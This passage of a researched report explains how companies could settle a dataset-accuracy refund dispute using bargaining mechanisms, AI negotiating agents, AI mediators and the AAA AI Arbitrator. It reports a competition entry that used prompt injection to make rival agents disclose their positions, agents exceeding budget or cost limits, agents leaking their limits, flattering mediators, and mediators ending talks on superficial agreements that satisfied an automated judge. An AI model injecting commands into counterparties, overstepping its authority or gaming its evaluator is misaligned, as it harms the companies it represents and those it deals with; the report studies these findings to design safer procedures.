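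Getting both parties to state their true limits costs money. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $1,000 for something and the seller would accept $910. An intermediary could charge the buyer the seller's figure, $910, and pay the seller the buyer's figure, $1,000. Each party's own figure then affects whether the deal happens but not what that party pays or receives, so neither can gain by misstating it. But the intermediary loses $90 on the deal, and if it tried to recover the money through a joining fee, some parties would stay away. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) likewise states that efficient trade is impossible unless someone covers some of the losses.

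Without a subsidy, some worthwhile deals fail. In the textbook case, each side's true limit is equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, say $2,000 wide, and the price is halfway between the limits they state. In the best-known equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), both sides exaggerate, and they agree only if their true limits overlap by at least a quarter of the range, here $500. About 44% of the worthwhile deals fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so the parties lose only about 16% of the possible benefit. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that in this case no unsubsidised procedure does better on average.

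Designers of software agents faced the same trade-off long ago. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied agents that kept private how much they valued their goals. Their strict mechanism gave designers less reason to build manipulative agents than their tolerant one did, but it was less efficient.

### An intermediary made of code

Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration of one such mechanism. Despite its name, the arbiter decides no disputes. It is a program that receives two private limits and works out a price. The buyer's side records what it wants and the most it will pay. The seller's program, rather than its language model, submits a sealed bid with the least it will accept. If the buyer's ceiling is above the catalogue price, the arbiter uses the catalogue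 price instead. It then picks the price that gives the largest product of the two sides' gains:

(ceiling − price) × (price − floor)

This is the solution to the bargaining problem that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. When both sides have equal weight, it falls halfway between their limits. With a catalogue price of $1,050, a floor of $910 and a ceiling of $1,000, the price is $955. With a ceiling of $900, the arbiter reports that no agreement is possible. The consumer must approve an offer before the system holds any money. The dataset companies could use the same method for their refund. If they entered their true limits of $2,400 and $3,100, the result would be $2,750.

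Either party can gain by entering a figure other than its true limit. If Cognizant's buyer enters $920 instead of $1,000, the price falls from $955 to $915. If the seller enters $990 instead of $910, the price rises to $995. Each dollar of exaggeration moves the price by 50 cents, as long as the two sides still reach a deal. If both exaggerate this much, the arbiter reports no agreement because $920 is below $990, and they lose a deal worth $90 between them.

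A buyer can gain by understating its limit, even though it risks losing the deal. Suppose the price is set halfway between the two sides' figures, and the buyer's true limit is $1,000. The buyer knows only that the seller's floor is equally likely to be anywhere between $800 and $1,000, and the seller states it truthfully. If the buyer enters $1,000, it always gets a deal and gains $50 on average. Its best choice is to enter about $933, which misses the deal a third of the time but gains about $67 on average.

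Cognizant bars the language models from filling in the figures, so an overly agreeable model cannot give money away. But the company that writes the seller's program can still enter a false floor, and Cognizant concedes that the method does not guarantee truthful bids. The price also reveals the limits. A buyer who entered $1,000 and sees $955 can work out that the floor was $910, and can enter $911 next time. The latest version, in Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), restricts repeated negotiations over identical hotel bookings, so an agent cannot find the floor through repeated offers. That does little to stop a buyer who completes one booking and then asks about the following week.

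The arbiter is much better at enforcing limits. It never agrees to a price outside the figures it holds, and it always produces the same result from the same bids. But it can only divide money, so it could not take into account a seller's offer to relabel 5,000 rows of the dataset. Both companies would also have to trust whoever runs it, and Cognizant expects that this will need to be a third party both sides accept.

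### When language models do the bargaining

The alternative is to let language models exchange offers in ordinary words. Researchers ran several large experiments on this in 2025 and 2026, all of them about sales rather than disputes. A buyer's budget corresponds to a company's settlement limit. The main difference is that either side can usually abandon a sale at no cost, but if settlement talks fail, each side must pay its share of an arbitration.

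The experiments give the clearest evidence on whether agents stay within their authority. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over cars, electronics and homes, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% below that cost to 20% above the retail price. The researchers instructed both agents to reject any deal that was below cost for the seller or over budget for the buyer. Buyers exceeded their budgets at rates from 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, with OpenAI's o3 at 2.7%. Sellers went below cost at rates from 0.3% to 7.9%.

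Newer models probably do better than these, but the problem has not disappeared. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports, from 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models, that the models accept losing deals and fail to walk away when no profitable price exists. If a company's agent settled 10,000 small claims a year and exceeded its limit in 1% of them, the company would sign about 100 unauthorised settlements. A program that checks each offer against the limit before the agent can send it would prevent all of them at almost no cost.

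Agents also gave their limits away. Buyers in Zhu's experiment had instructions not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many did so as soon as the seller asked. Some sellers then quoted prices near the budget, even above the retail price, and the buyers accepted. Buyers with generous budgets also bargained less, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. A company would therefore do better to give its agent a ceiling for the current round than its full settlement authority.

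Some agents have extracted information from their opponents by attacking them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents based on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a flat and a job. The entry that claimed the most value used prompt injection, in this case commands that made opposing agents reveal their positions. Its author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations. The other agents rated the entry among the worst 4% to deal with, which kept it from winning overall.

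The entry with the best combined results made the agent prepare in writing before it negotiated, protected those notes from the other side, and reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations. Across all the entries, agents with warm instructions closed more deals but claimed less in them than other agents did. In Bergemann's tournament, the models that conceded quickly got the smallest share as buyers and also closed the fewest purchases. The most successful model opened with a price far above its cost and then came down gradually. These results need not contradict the finding on warm instructions, because an agent can be friendly while holding to its figure.

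A larger model negotiated better prices in an experiment with real goods. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and that nobody approved a deal before it was final. One man ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned. The researchers also ran parallel markets that randomly assigned each person either the large model, Claude Opus 4.5, or the small one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus earned $2.68 more when it sold an item and paid $2.45 less when it bought one, compared with a median price of $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while in another market Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

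The people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, and those with the stronger model rated theirs 4.05. The participants were a small group of colleagues who had volunteered, but the result is a warning to companies that judge their agents by staff satisfaction with the results. Zhu and colleagues also found that, against a strong buyer, sellers with weaker models earned 7% to 14% less than a strong seller did, while buyers with weaker models overpaid by only 1% to 2%. These figures come from the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

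A language model may not be the best negotiator available, either. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament in a simulated freight market among nine other negotiating programs, some with hand-written rules and some that had learned from data. They separately compared nine language models with the strongest of these programs under the same rules. The language models lost significantly in 32 of 36 comparisons with the top two and won none. The models had at most 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the result does not cover the largest commercial systems. Unlike parties to a dispute, companies in this market could also lose a deal to rivals. One model made a match in only 2.5% of its negotiations because its answers took longer than the 90 seconds allowed, and a company could also lose a settlement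 if its model answered too slowly.

Agents may also settle too early. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft researchers, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. When the customers' agents had ideal search results, some models came close to the best possible outcome. But all the models favoured the first proposal they received, so a fast reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as a better offer. In settlement talks, an agent with this bias would accept the other side's opening figure. A company can reduce this risk by calculating its own limit before the first message arrives and requiring its agent to make at least one counteroffer.

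### Forecasting the award

Disagreement about the odds closes the zone of possible agreement, so a forecast that both sides believe would reopen it. In the dataset dispute, no settlement is possible if the buyer puts its chance of winning at 80% and the seller puts it at 50%. If a forecast brought them both to 65%, any refund between $2,650 and $3,850 would suit them.

The American Arbitration Association (2026) began selling something close to this in March. Its Resolution Simulator uses the same reasoning as the association's AI arbitrator to produce a non-binding simulated decision. It covers commercial and construction disputes that an arbitrator would decide on documents alone. The association suggests that companies use it to plan their case, agree internally on how strong it is, or decide whether to settle or mediate.

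The association designed the simulator for use by one party at a time, however, which limits its value for settling. The buyer would submit its 91% measurement and its own account of the contract, and the seller would do the same with its 96%. Forecasts based on these one-sided files could easily move the parties' estimates further apart. The simulator also gives a decision rather than a probability of winning. If the decision favours the buyer, the buyer still doesn't know whether its chance is 55% or 95%, a difference worth $2,000 in a $5,000 dispute. The announcement gives no figures on how often the simulator matches real awards or whether users settle more often.

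The dataset companies could get more from such a tool by agreeing on one file with both test reports and both arguments, running the simulator on it, and sharing the result. Without a simulator, they can exchange their test samples. If the buyer sees that half of the seller's "correct" labels depend on a generous reading of two categories, or the seller sees that the buyer tested only 100 rows, one of the estimates should change.

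### Rules for the talks

A limit on rounds stops agents from bargaining forever. In Zhu's experiment, some weaker buyers kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its final price, until the talks hit the cap of 30 rounds. The freight market allowed each side six turns. For one refund on one dataset, four written offers each within five working days should be enough. The parties should count only formal offers toward the limit. Bergemann and colleagues had their agents make offers through one command and send chat messages through another, so it was always clear whether a figure was binding. Companies should do the same, because a message like "we could probably live with $2,800" could otherwise cause a second dispute.

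A named person should set and sign the agent's settlement limit, and a program should enforce it. The company calculates this limit with the settlement formula, using its own honest estimate of the odds. Non-monetary terms need separate permission. Authority to refund $2,500 should not also let an agent admit that the labels were wrong, because the seller may have sold the same data to other customers. Each side should also check that the other side's agent has authority to settle, since otherwise the other principal could disown the deal.

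Each company should hide its agent's limit and notes from the other party. An arbitrator might also take the seller's offer of $2,500 as a sign that the seller thinks it was at fault. American courts generally don't let a party use a settlement offer to prove that a claim is valid, but arbitrators usually have more freedom over evidence, so the parties should write the rule into their agreement. Agents log everything, which makes offers harder to protect, so the companies should keep offers out of the log that goes to the arbitrator. A company also should not draft its arbitration claim with the agent that negotiated if that agent still has the whole exchange in its memory.

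Finally, the agreement should state what ends the talks, so that a party that gains from delay cannot prolong them. The obvious triggers are the last round, the deadline, a written refusal, or two working days without a reply. As a last step, each company could send a sealed limit to a program like Cognizant's. If the limits overlap, the program returns the midpoint; otherwise, the dispute moves to the next step that day. A mediator may still find a settlement when the limits don't overlap, since both sides had reason to exaggerate. The talks should also pause any deadline for filing a claim. Otherwise, under the 72-hour deadline in Stone's draft, a buyer that spent five days negotiating in good faith would lose its right to complain.

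## Bringing in a mediator

The talks over the dataset failed because the buyer put its chance of winning at 80%, the seller put the buyer's chance at 50%, and no refund suited both. A mediator cannot order either company to change its position, but it can find out why the two estimates differ, and each company may tell the mediator things it would never tell the other.

### From opening statements to a signature

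Before the mediation starts, the companies sign a short agreement that names the mediator, sets an end time and keeps the negotiation rules on confidential offers, the paused filing deadline and the named person who signs for each company. One working day is enough for a $5,000 dispute.

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the remaining steps precisely enough to program them. The mediator summarises the dispute, hears each side's claims, checks the facts and drafts a solution, leads the bargaining over that draft, and writes up the result. Removing any one of these stages made the results noticeably worse, while extra rounds of bargaining helped only a little. The design has no stage for private talks, which human mediators use a great deal, so the dataset companies should add one.

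In the opening statements, each side tells the mediator what happened and what it wants, and the other side hears it. An agent's statement can be a file with the contract, the test report, the sum claimed and a page of argument. The mediator then sends both sides its own summary to correct. In the dataset dispute, the summary would immediately show that neither test report explains how the tester scored a row with two defensible labels.

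The mediator then talks to each company alone and passes on only what that company has marked as shareable. Suppose the buyer reveals that it needs clean data for a training run in ten days. The seller admits that temporary staff rushed the labels in two categories, and that it could have them redone for about five cents a row. Neither would say this openly, since the buyer's deadline would weaken its bargaining position and the seller's admission could make it lose the arbitration. Human mediators often have no such conversation before the first joint session. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantive contact beforehand in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases.

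Next, the mediator checks the facts by drawing 400 rows at random and having both companies score them again. They agree that 364 are correct and 16 are wrong. The other 20 rows each have two defensible labels, and the seller counted these rows as correct while the buyer counted them as wrong. The companies agree on a written rule for such rows, and an independent annotator applies it, marking ten correct and ten wrong. The accuracy is therefore 374 out of 400, or 93.5%.

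The buyer's shortfall is now 1.5 points rather than four, which makes a full refund less likely, so the buyer lowers its estimate to 65%. The seller can no longer rely on its 96%, so it raises its estimate of the buyer's chance to 55%, though it can still argue that a dataset that was exactly 95% accurate would score this badly about one time in ten. By the settlement formula, with arbitration still costing $600 each, the buyer should now accept anything above $2,650 and the seller should pay up to $3,350.

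From its private talks, the mediator thinks it can propose a better deal than a plain $3,000 refund. Most of the wrong labels are in the two rushed categories, which cover about 6,000 rows. Relabelling them would cost the seller $300. The buyer would pay another firm $600 for the same job and lose a week, so it values the work at about $900. If the seller refunds $2,400 and relabels the rows, the buyer gets about $3,300 in value and the seller gives up $2,700. Each is about $300 better off than with the plain refund.

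The mediator sends both sides the same proposal and asks each for a private yes or no. If both accept, it announces a deal. If either refuses, it says only that there is no deal, so the company that refused never learns whether the other would have accepted.

A settlement should cover the refund, the rows to relabel, the date, the test for the new labels and the release of the escrow money. The companies might keep $900 of the seller's share in escrow until the new labels pass the test. If the mediation fails, the record should give the dates and state that the companies did not agree, but leave out any offers. The companies should decide at the start whether an arbitrator may see the re-scored sample, because if so, even a failed mediation will have settled the accuracy figure.

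| Step | What an AI mediator could do within minutes | What could take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statements | Read both files, draft a summary and collect corrections | Finding records that a company has not kept in order |
| Private talks | Question both sides at the same time | Questions that an agent must pass to its principal |
| Checking facts | Draw the sample, compare scores and list the rows that differ | A person judging the disputed rows |
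| Proposals | Draft packages and collect private answers | Permission for terms outside an agent's authority |
| Settlement or failure | Write the text and record the result | A signature from the named person |

These times are estimates, since nobody has published timings for a mediation between two companies' agents. The simulated negotiations in *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) lasted one to three hours, mainly because the models playing the parties reasoned at length before speaking. Those talks had several parties and several issues, so a dispute over one refund should be much faster to settle.

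### What a mediator without power can add

The re-scored sample helped because both sides could see it. A mediator can also help by withholding information. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, modelled two states that might go to war, each knowing only its own strength. They compared an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement with a mediator who can only recommend one, and found that the mediator can be equally effective by not revealing to a strong party that its opponent is weak.

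The same idea applies to refunds. Suppose each company knows only whether its own case is strong or weak. A buyer with a strong case expects to net $1,900 from arbitration, after $600 in costs, if the seller's case is also strong, and $3,400 if it is weak. If the buyer learned that the seller's case was weak, it would refuse any refund below $3,400.

The mediator hears both sides in private and recommends $2,500 whenever both are strong. When a strong buyer faces a weak seller, it recommends $2,500 half the time and $3,500 the other half. If strong and weak sellers are equally common, a strong buyer who receives a $2,500 recommendation has a one in three chance of facing a weak seller. Arbitration is then worth $2,400 to the buyer on average, so it accepts. If the mediator recommended $2,500 in every case, the chance of facing a weak seller would be one in two, arbitration would be worth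 $2,650, and the buyer would refuse.

Direct talks can't achieve this, because an agent that admits its weakness to the other side cannot obscure that admission afterwards. Hörner and colleagues attribute the mediator's advantage to collecting confidential information before it recommends anything. In an earlier version, Horner, Morelli and Squintani (2010) found that mediation improves on direct talks when the conflict is intense or when the parties have a lot of private information. A mediator usually has to leave some disputes unsettled, because weak companies would claim to be strong if that always got them a better deal. The theory describes the best result the parties could reach, and a little dishonesty may be enough to prevent it.

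In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), Kydd asked when a party should believe a mediator. Mediators often urge one side to make a concession by warning that the other will otherwise fight. Kydd argued that such a warning can be crucial, since Argentina would presumably not have seized the Falkland Islands if it had known that Britain would fight. But a mediator who is "simply interested in minimizing the probability of war", as Kydd put it, has a reason to give this warning whether or not it is true (quoted in *Which side are you on?*, Harvard Gazette, 2002).

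Suppose the mediator tells the buyer that the seller will go to arbitration rather than pay more than $3,000. If the mediator cares only about reaching a settlement, it would say the same about any seller, so the buyer learns nothing. The warning is more believable if the buyer's trade association supplied the mediator and wants the buyer to get as much as possible, but the seller would then have little reason to trust the mediator when it asked the seller to pay more. A provider that advertises its AI mediator's settlement rate may therefore give parties a reason to doubt what the mediator tells them. Evidence like the re-scored sample avoids much of this problem because the parties can check it themselves.

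Hörner and Kydd reach different conclusions about neutral mediators partly because Hörner's mediator commits in advance to a rule for turning private reports into recommendations, while Kydd's chooses what to say as it goes along. Ordinary software can work like Hörner's mediator. Both companies can read the program, record its hash and confirm that nobody changed it, and only their private messages need to stay secret. A language model that improvises its messages is closer to Kydd's mediator, even if its instructions are neutral.

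The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz use "mediator" to mean something stronger, a program that makes the move for any player who lets it. Any player can still choose its own move instead. Suppose each dataset company is deciding whether to pay $400 for an expert witness. If only one side hired an expert, the expected award would shift by $700 in its favour, and two experts would cancel out. Each company does better by hiring one whatever the other does, so both hire and each loses $400.

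Suppose each company can give a program control of its expert budget. If both do, the program hires nobody. If only one does, the program hires an expert for that company. A company that stays out therefore faces an opponent with an expert, and its best option is to hire its own and lose $400. Joining costs nothing if the other company joins too, so neither has a reason to leave. This scheme suits agents because a company can give a program real control over a budget, and both sides can read the program's rules in advance. It fails if a company hands over one budget and secretly pays an expert from another.

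This program acts rather than advises, so it does not fit the ordinary meaning of mediation. Cognizant's pricing program works similarly when two companies give it their sealed limits and agree to accept its price.

### Experiments with human disputants

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues published in 2024, was an early system for helping people find agreement on social and political issues. According to Bergen and Kraus, language models write statements that a group might accept, and another model ranks them by predicting each member's preferences. This resembles the proposal stage of a mediation, except that nobody in the group has to pay for an agreement.

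*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, September 2026) reports an experiment closer to commerce, in which 164 people in the United States each played an online seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. The buyer claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey and wanted a refund, and the seller replied that the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. They could bargain over the refund, both reviews and any apologies. Beforehand, the sellers divided 100 points among these issues according to how much each mattered to them. Sellers earned a bonus of up to $3 for a good deal and nothing extra if either side walked out.

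Of the sellers, 59 had no mediator, 50 had a human mediator and 55 had an AI mediator. After every message, a small version of GPT-5 rated how much the dispute needed help on a scale of one to ten. If the score was above seven, the full GPT-5 wrote to the parties. The human mediators had nearly the same instructions, which were to step in if there were insults, deadlock, misunderstandings, impossible demands or a request for help.

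The talks failed in 47.3% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). A study would need about 800 disputes in each group to reliably detect a real reduction of seven percentage points, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether AI mediators settle more disputes.

Other effects were clearer. Negative emotion in sellers' messages, scored from zero to one, fell from 0.24 before an AI mediator's message to 0.18 after it, but did not change significantly when the mediator was human. A language model did the scoring, and it agreed only moderately with human raters. The AI mediator also suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message it offered the parties a choice between a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and a partial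 refund if the buyer kept it. A human mediator wrote only that both sides would have to compromise.

When the two sides cared about different issues, sellers with the AI mediator scored more points than those with a human mediator (p = 0.04). The difference in both sides' combined points was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The human mediators were crowd workers without professional training, so this does not show how the AI would compare with an experienced mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side valued each issue, which a real mediator would have to find out.

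Bergen and Kraus tested whether an AI could learn a party's preferences in a private talk. They had 38 students prepare for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Of these, 20 talked for eight to ten minutes with an AI system built on GPT-4o, and 18 talked for the same length of time with professional mediators. The AI system inferred the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals. But 36.6% of its messages affirmed the student in some way, compared with 18.9% of the professionals' messages. On average, the students who talked to the AI came away attaching slightly more importance to their demands, while those who talked to a professional attached less.

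The researchers then told the system to challenge vague answers and to ask what would happen if the roommates disagreed. Among 22 new students, the rate of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. The students' trust in the mediator still rose, but less than with the first version, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. Nobody in either study went on to negotiate, so it is unknown whether the preparation led to better settlements.

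### When a mediator should speak

Experiments with simulated people can cover many more disputes. Chen and colleagues took 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court and ran over 14,000 mediations, with a language model playing both the parties and the mediator. A mediation counted as a success only if every party accepted the final solution. With no special instructions, 82% succeeded. They then told one or all of the parties to behave in a particular way.

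| Behaviour | Success when one party behaves this way | Success when all parties do |
|---|---|---|
| Compromising | 95% | 99% |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% |
| Competing | 29% | 11% |

Most mediations failed if even one party cared only about winning. Parties that gave in easily almost always settled, but they rated their satisfaction at 53 out of 100, compared with 59 when everyone compromised. Mediation succeeded in 36% of cases rewritten to include misconduct by one side, such as deception, and in 68% of those rewritten to include an outside cause, such as a natural disaster or a change of policy.

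Legal experts compared 20 of the simulated mediations with versions that human experts had reconstructed from the same cases, and had no preference on most points. The dialogue therefore looks realistic, but the comparison doesn't show that real parties would accept the same offers. The model that ran most of the simulations found only 30% of the legal provisions that human experts had listed, or 36% with a search tool, so an AI mediator should not be the parties' only source on what the law requires.

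Liu and colleagues tested how readily a mediator should speak up, using six training cases from Harvard Law School's negotiation programme with Claude Sonnet 4 playing the parties. One mediator had simple instructions. The other looked for misunderstandings, emotional problems, faulty reasoning and poor communication, and usually spoke sooner. A separate model scored how much the parties' agreement grew during each conversation. With competitive parties, the average gain was 6.83 percentage points without a mediator, 7.01 with the simple mediator and 10.65 with the more attentive one. With parties that avoided conflict, it was 17.49 points without a mediator, 14.31 with the simple one and 13.25 with the more attentive one.

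Each of these averages comes from 30 conversations, so small differences mean little. Still, the pattern makes sense, because parties that were already dealing with the easier issues first gained nothing from interruptions, while parties in deadlock had less to lose. Liu and colleagues also found almost no relationship between an intervention's skill score and whether agreement grew faster afterwards. They suggest that some good interventions bring hidden disagreements into the open, which lowers agreement for a while. It's also possible that the scores, which came from a language model, do not measure what helps.

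What the mediator says seems to matter more. In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 972 real mediations from published Chinese casebooks and labelled the mediator's approach at each turn, using 11 categories such as asking for the facts or inviting one side to see the other's view. They trained a small model to choose the approach and a language model to write the words. In simulated disputes, this system succeeded in 90.7% of cases, compared with 67.7% when it chose approaches at random.

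Some of the AI mediators in these tests ended the talks on a superficial agreement that left some of the parties' claims unsettled, which could satisfy the language model judging whether each mediation had succeeded. To catch this, Wei and colleagues also measured how far each party's attitude had moved by the end. On that measure, their trained mediator scored about 9% below the best of the untrained systems, even though it settled more cases. They attribute this to its training, which did not directly reward changing attitudes. Two models built for legal work did worse than the general ones, so specialist legal knowledge was no substitute for skill in conversation.

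### When both disputants are agents

In all of these experiments, at least one side was a person or a model imitating one. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, tested agents that represented software instead. On a simulated power grid, one program's goal was to keep costs down by running diesel generators and discharging batteries while electricity was expensive. The other's was to save the fuel and keep the batteries charged for an emergency. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 negotiated for each program without revealing the formula behind that program's preferences.

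The researchers ran 20 trials of each of three methods. In the first, the agents negotiated directly. In the second, a mediator agent collected their proposals and sent back compromises. In the third, a fixed program calculated the compromises. The researchers scored each side's result from zero (the worst possible) to one (the best).

| Method | Cost program | Emergency program | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
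| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Mediator agent | 0.51 | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| Fixed program | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.19 |
| Midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three methods beat splitting the difference, but the mediator did worst of the three on the combined score. Poudel and colleagues report that adding structure made the results more consistent and fairer but somewhat less efficient. The average scores don't support the claim about fairness, since the gap between the two sides was 0.12 with the mediator and 0.07 without. But the claim is about individual trials, and direct negotiation may have favoured one side in some trials and the other side in others, so that the gaps partly cancelled out in the average. Inconsistent results might not matter to a company with thousands of small disputes, but for a company with one large dispute, consistency could matter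 more than a slightly better average.

The mediator and the fixed program both aimed for a weighted average of the two proposals, giving more weight to the side that had moved further towards the last compromise. In the program, a side's weight is the distance from its opening proposal to that compromise, divided by the distance from its current proposal. Suppose a buyer asks for a refund of $4,000 and the seller offers $2,000, which makes the first compromise $3,000. The buyer then comes down to $3,500, and the seller doesn't move. The buyer's weight is 1,000 ÷ 500 = 2, and the seller's is 1, so the new compromise is (2 × $3,500 + $2,000) ÷ 3 = $3,000. A plain average would be $2,750, so the weighting keeps the buyer from losing ground by conceding first.

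Rival companies could abuse this rule. If the buyer opened at $5,000, the first compromise would be $3,500. The buyer could end the process by accepting that figure immediately, and would collect $500 more than with its honest opening. In the experiment, the agents had little chance to bluff because their opening proposals came from a tool that calculated each program's actual preferences. Companies in a dispute would need a rule that doesn't reward inflated openings, or evidence to check the openings against.

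The fixed program could also fail to bring the agents together. In the trial described in detail, direct negotiation took five rounds and the mediator took nine. After ten rounds with the fixed program, one agent still wanted to charge the batteries and the other to discharge them, so the program imposed its last weighted average. Imposing a result is closer to arbitration than mediation, and companies should agree beforehand whether they want such a default.

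### Which findings carry over to agents

The calming effect that Hale and Gratch measured probably matters least, because an agent has no hurt feelings to soothe, although a language model that learned from human arguments may reproduce their tone. The people behind the agents can still be angry, especially if they suspect the other side of deceiving them, and one of them has to sign the settlement. A mediator could help by writing them a short, neutral explanation of the deal. The mediator's tendency to flatter may also matter less when an agent's limit is a fixed number, but it could mislead a manager who reads the messages and concludes that the mediator agrees with the company.

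Finding trades seems more useful, because software can value a refund and a faster delivery differently, just as people do. However, the power-grid agents did not need a mediator to find their trade, which was already available. With all three methods, the cost program's agent gave up diesel power, which mattered less to it, and held out for the batteries. In the dataset dispute, the mediator could add something because neither side had offered to relabel the rows or wanted to explain why that would help. Agents with a narrow list of permitted topics will probably miss such trades more often than people do, unless their principals let them discuss the reasons behind their demands.

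The shortcuts that Wei and colleagues found could be worse when both parties are agents. In Microsoft's simulated market, agents favoured the first proposal they received, so a mediator that rushes to a settlement would easily get both to agree. A simple precaution is to make the mediator list every claim each side raised at the start, with the term that settles it or a note that the party dropped it. Each company's own program can then compare the whole package with the company's limit before anyone signs.

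## Taking the dispute to binding arbitration

Suppose the mediation over the dataset fails. Both companies accept that 93.5% of the labels are correct, but the buyer still wants its $5,000 back and the seller thinks a small price cut is enough. Someone must decide what "95% accuracy" entitles the buyer to. The buyer thinks it has a 65% chance of a full refund, and the seller thinks the chance is 55%.

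In an arbitration, one side files a claim and the other answers it. An arbitrator discloses any connection with either company before taking the case, and both sides then send evidence and arguments. Larger cases usually have a hearing with witnesses. The arbitrator then issues an award, and if the loser doesn't pay, the winner can ask a court to enforce it. A hearing would cost more than this dispute is worth, so the dataset companies need a procedure in which the arbitrator decides from documents alone.

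### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

The American Arbitration Association runs one such procedure, with AI doing much of the work. Its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the procedure in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties. By December 2026 its *AI Arbitrator* page also listed commercial cases, so the dataset companies could probably use the procedure if both are American. At launch, the association left cross-border disputes for a later phase.

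The procedure comes from the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), which took effect in February. The buyer files a claim on the association's platform, with a short account of the dispute, the remedy it wants and a copy of the arbitration clause, and pays $2,500. The seller has 10 business days to agree to the procedure and answer. If it refuses, and the contract provides for arbitration by the association, the case moves to the ordinary procedure and the buyer gets its $2,500 back.

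The buyer then has 10 business days to send its contract, test reports and arguments, the seller has 10 to respond, and the buyer has 10 to reply. If both sides use all their time, the last reply is due eight weeks after the first filing. A counterclaim adds two weeks, and extensions can add more.

As the documents arrive, the AI system summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and each party can correct the summaries of its own material. The system then writes a narrative of the whole case with a timeline, and both parties can comment on it. In the dataset dispute, the buyer could point out that the narrative left out the rule the companies had adopted for rows with two defensible labels.

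The system also picks a human arbitrator from the association's national roster. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association removes that arbitrator and the system picks another. The rules don't limit the number of objections or set a test that an objection must pass. A seller could therefore delay payment by objecting repeatedly, although the association can stop administering a case if a party breaks its standards of conduct.

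The human arbitrator reads the summaries and the parties' comments, and edits the system's list of the issues to decide. The system analyses those issues, the arbitrator comments on the analysis, and the system drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, change or rewrite the draft before signing it. The award is due five business days after the parties' deadline for comments. Afterwards, the parties can ask only for corrections of typing and arithmetic errors.

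The parties see the summaries but not the analysis or the draft. The buyer could therefore correct a statement that its sample had 100 rows, but not an inference that "95% accuracy" allows for a margin of error. It would first see that inference in the signed award, when it could no longer argue against it.

The association's web page assures users that the AI system does not decide cases on its own, but under the rules the parties consent to the system making "a preliminary decision" that the arbitrator reviews. How much these descriptions differ depends on how much work the arbitrator does. An intellectual property lawyer writing on Mondaq complained in March that the association had not published firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the file. He also wondered whether experienced arbitrators would want to spend their days reading AI drafts. Gorer (2026) similarly argues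 in *AI Arbitration* that people checking a machine's recommendation tend to accept it even when it is wrong.

The $2,500 fee covers both the association's administration and the arbitrator's pay, which gives some idea of how much review is affordable. If the arbitrator received half the fee and charged $400 an hour, that half would pay for about three hours. That is enough to check a draft against a short file, but not to work through a long file from the beginning.

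The parties can also agree at the start that the award will be advisory, in which case neither may cite it in later proceedings. They should check this setting, since the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for version 1.6 record that the platform had been setting filings to a binding award by default, though users must now choose between binding and advisory.

### The claimed savings and the cases so far

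The association claims that the AI Arbitrator cuts costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25%, but these figures are best read as a forecast by the seller of the service. In December 2025, Law360 (2025) reported much the same numbers as the savings the association expected in suitable cases, while National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) attributed them to early testing. The AI Arbitrator had not issued any awards as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association's web page now gives the same percentages for commercial cases, for which it has published no separate results.

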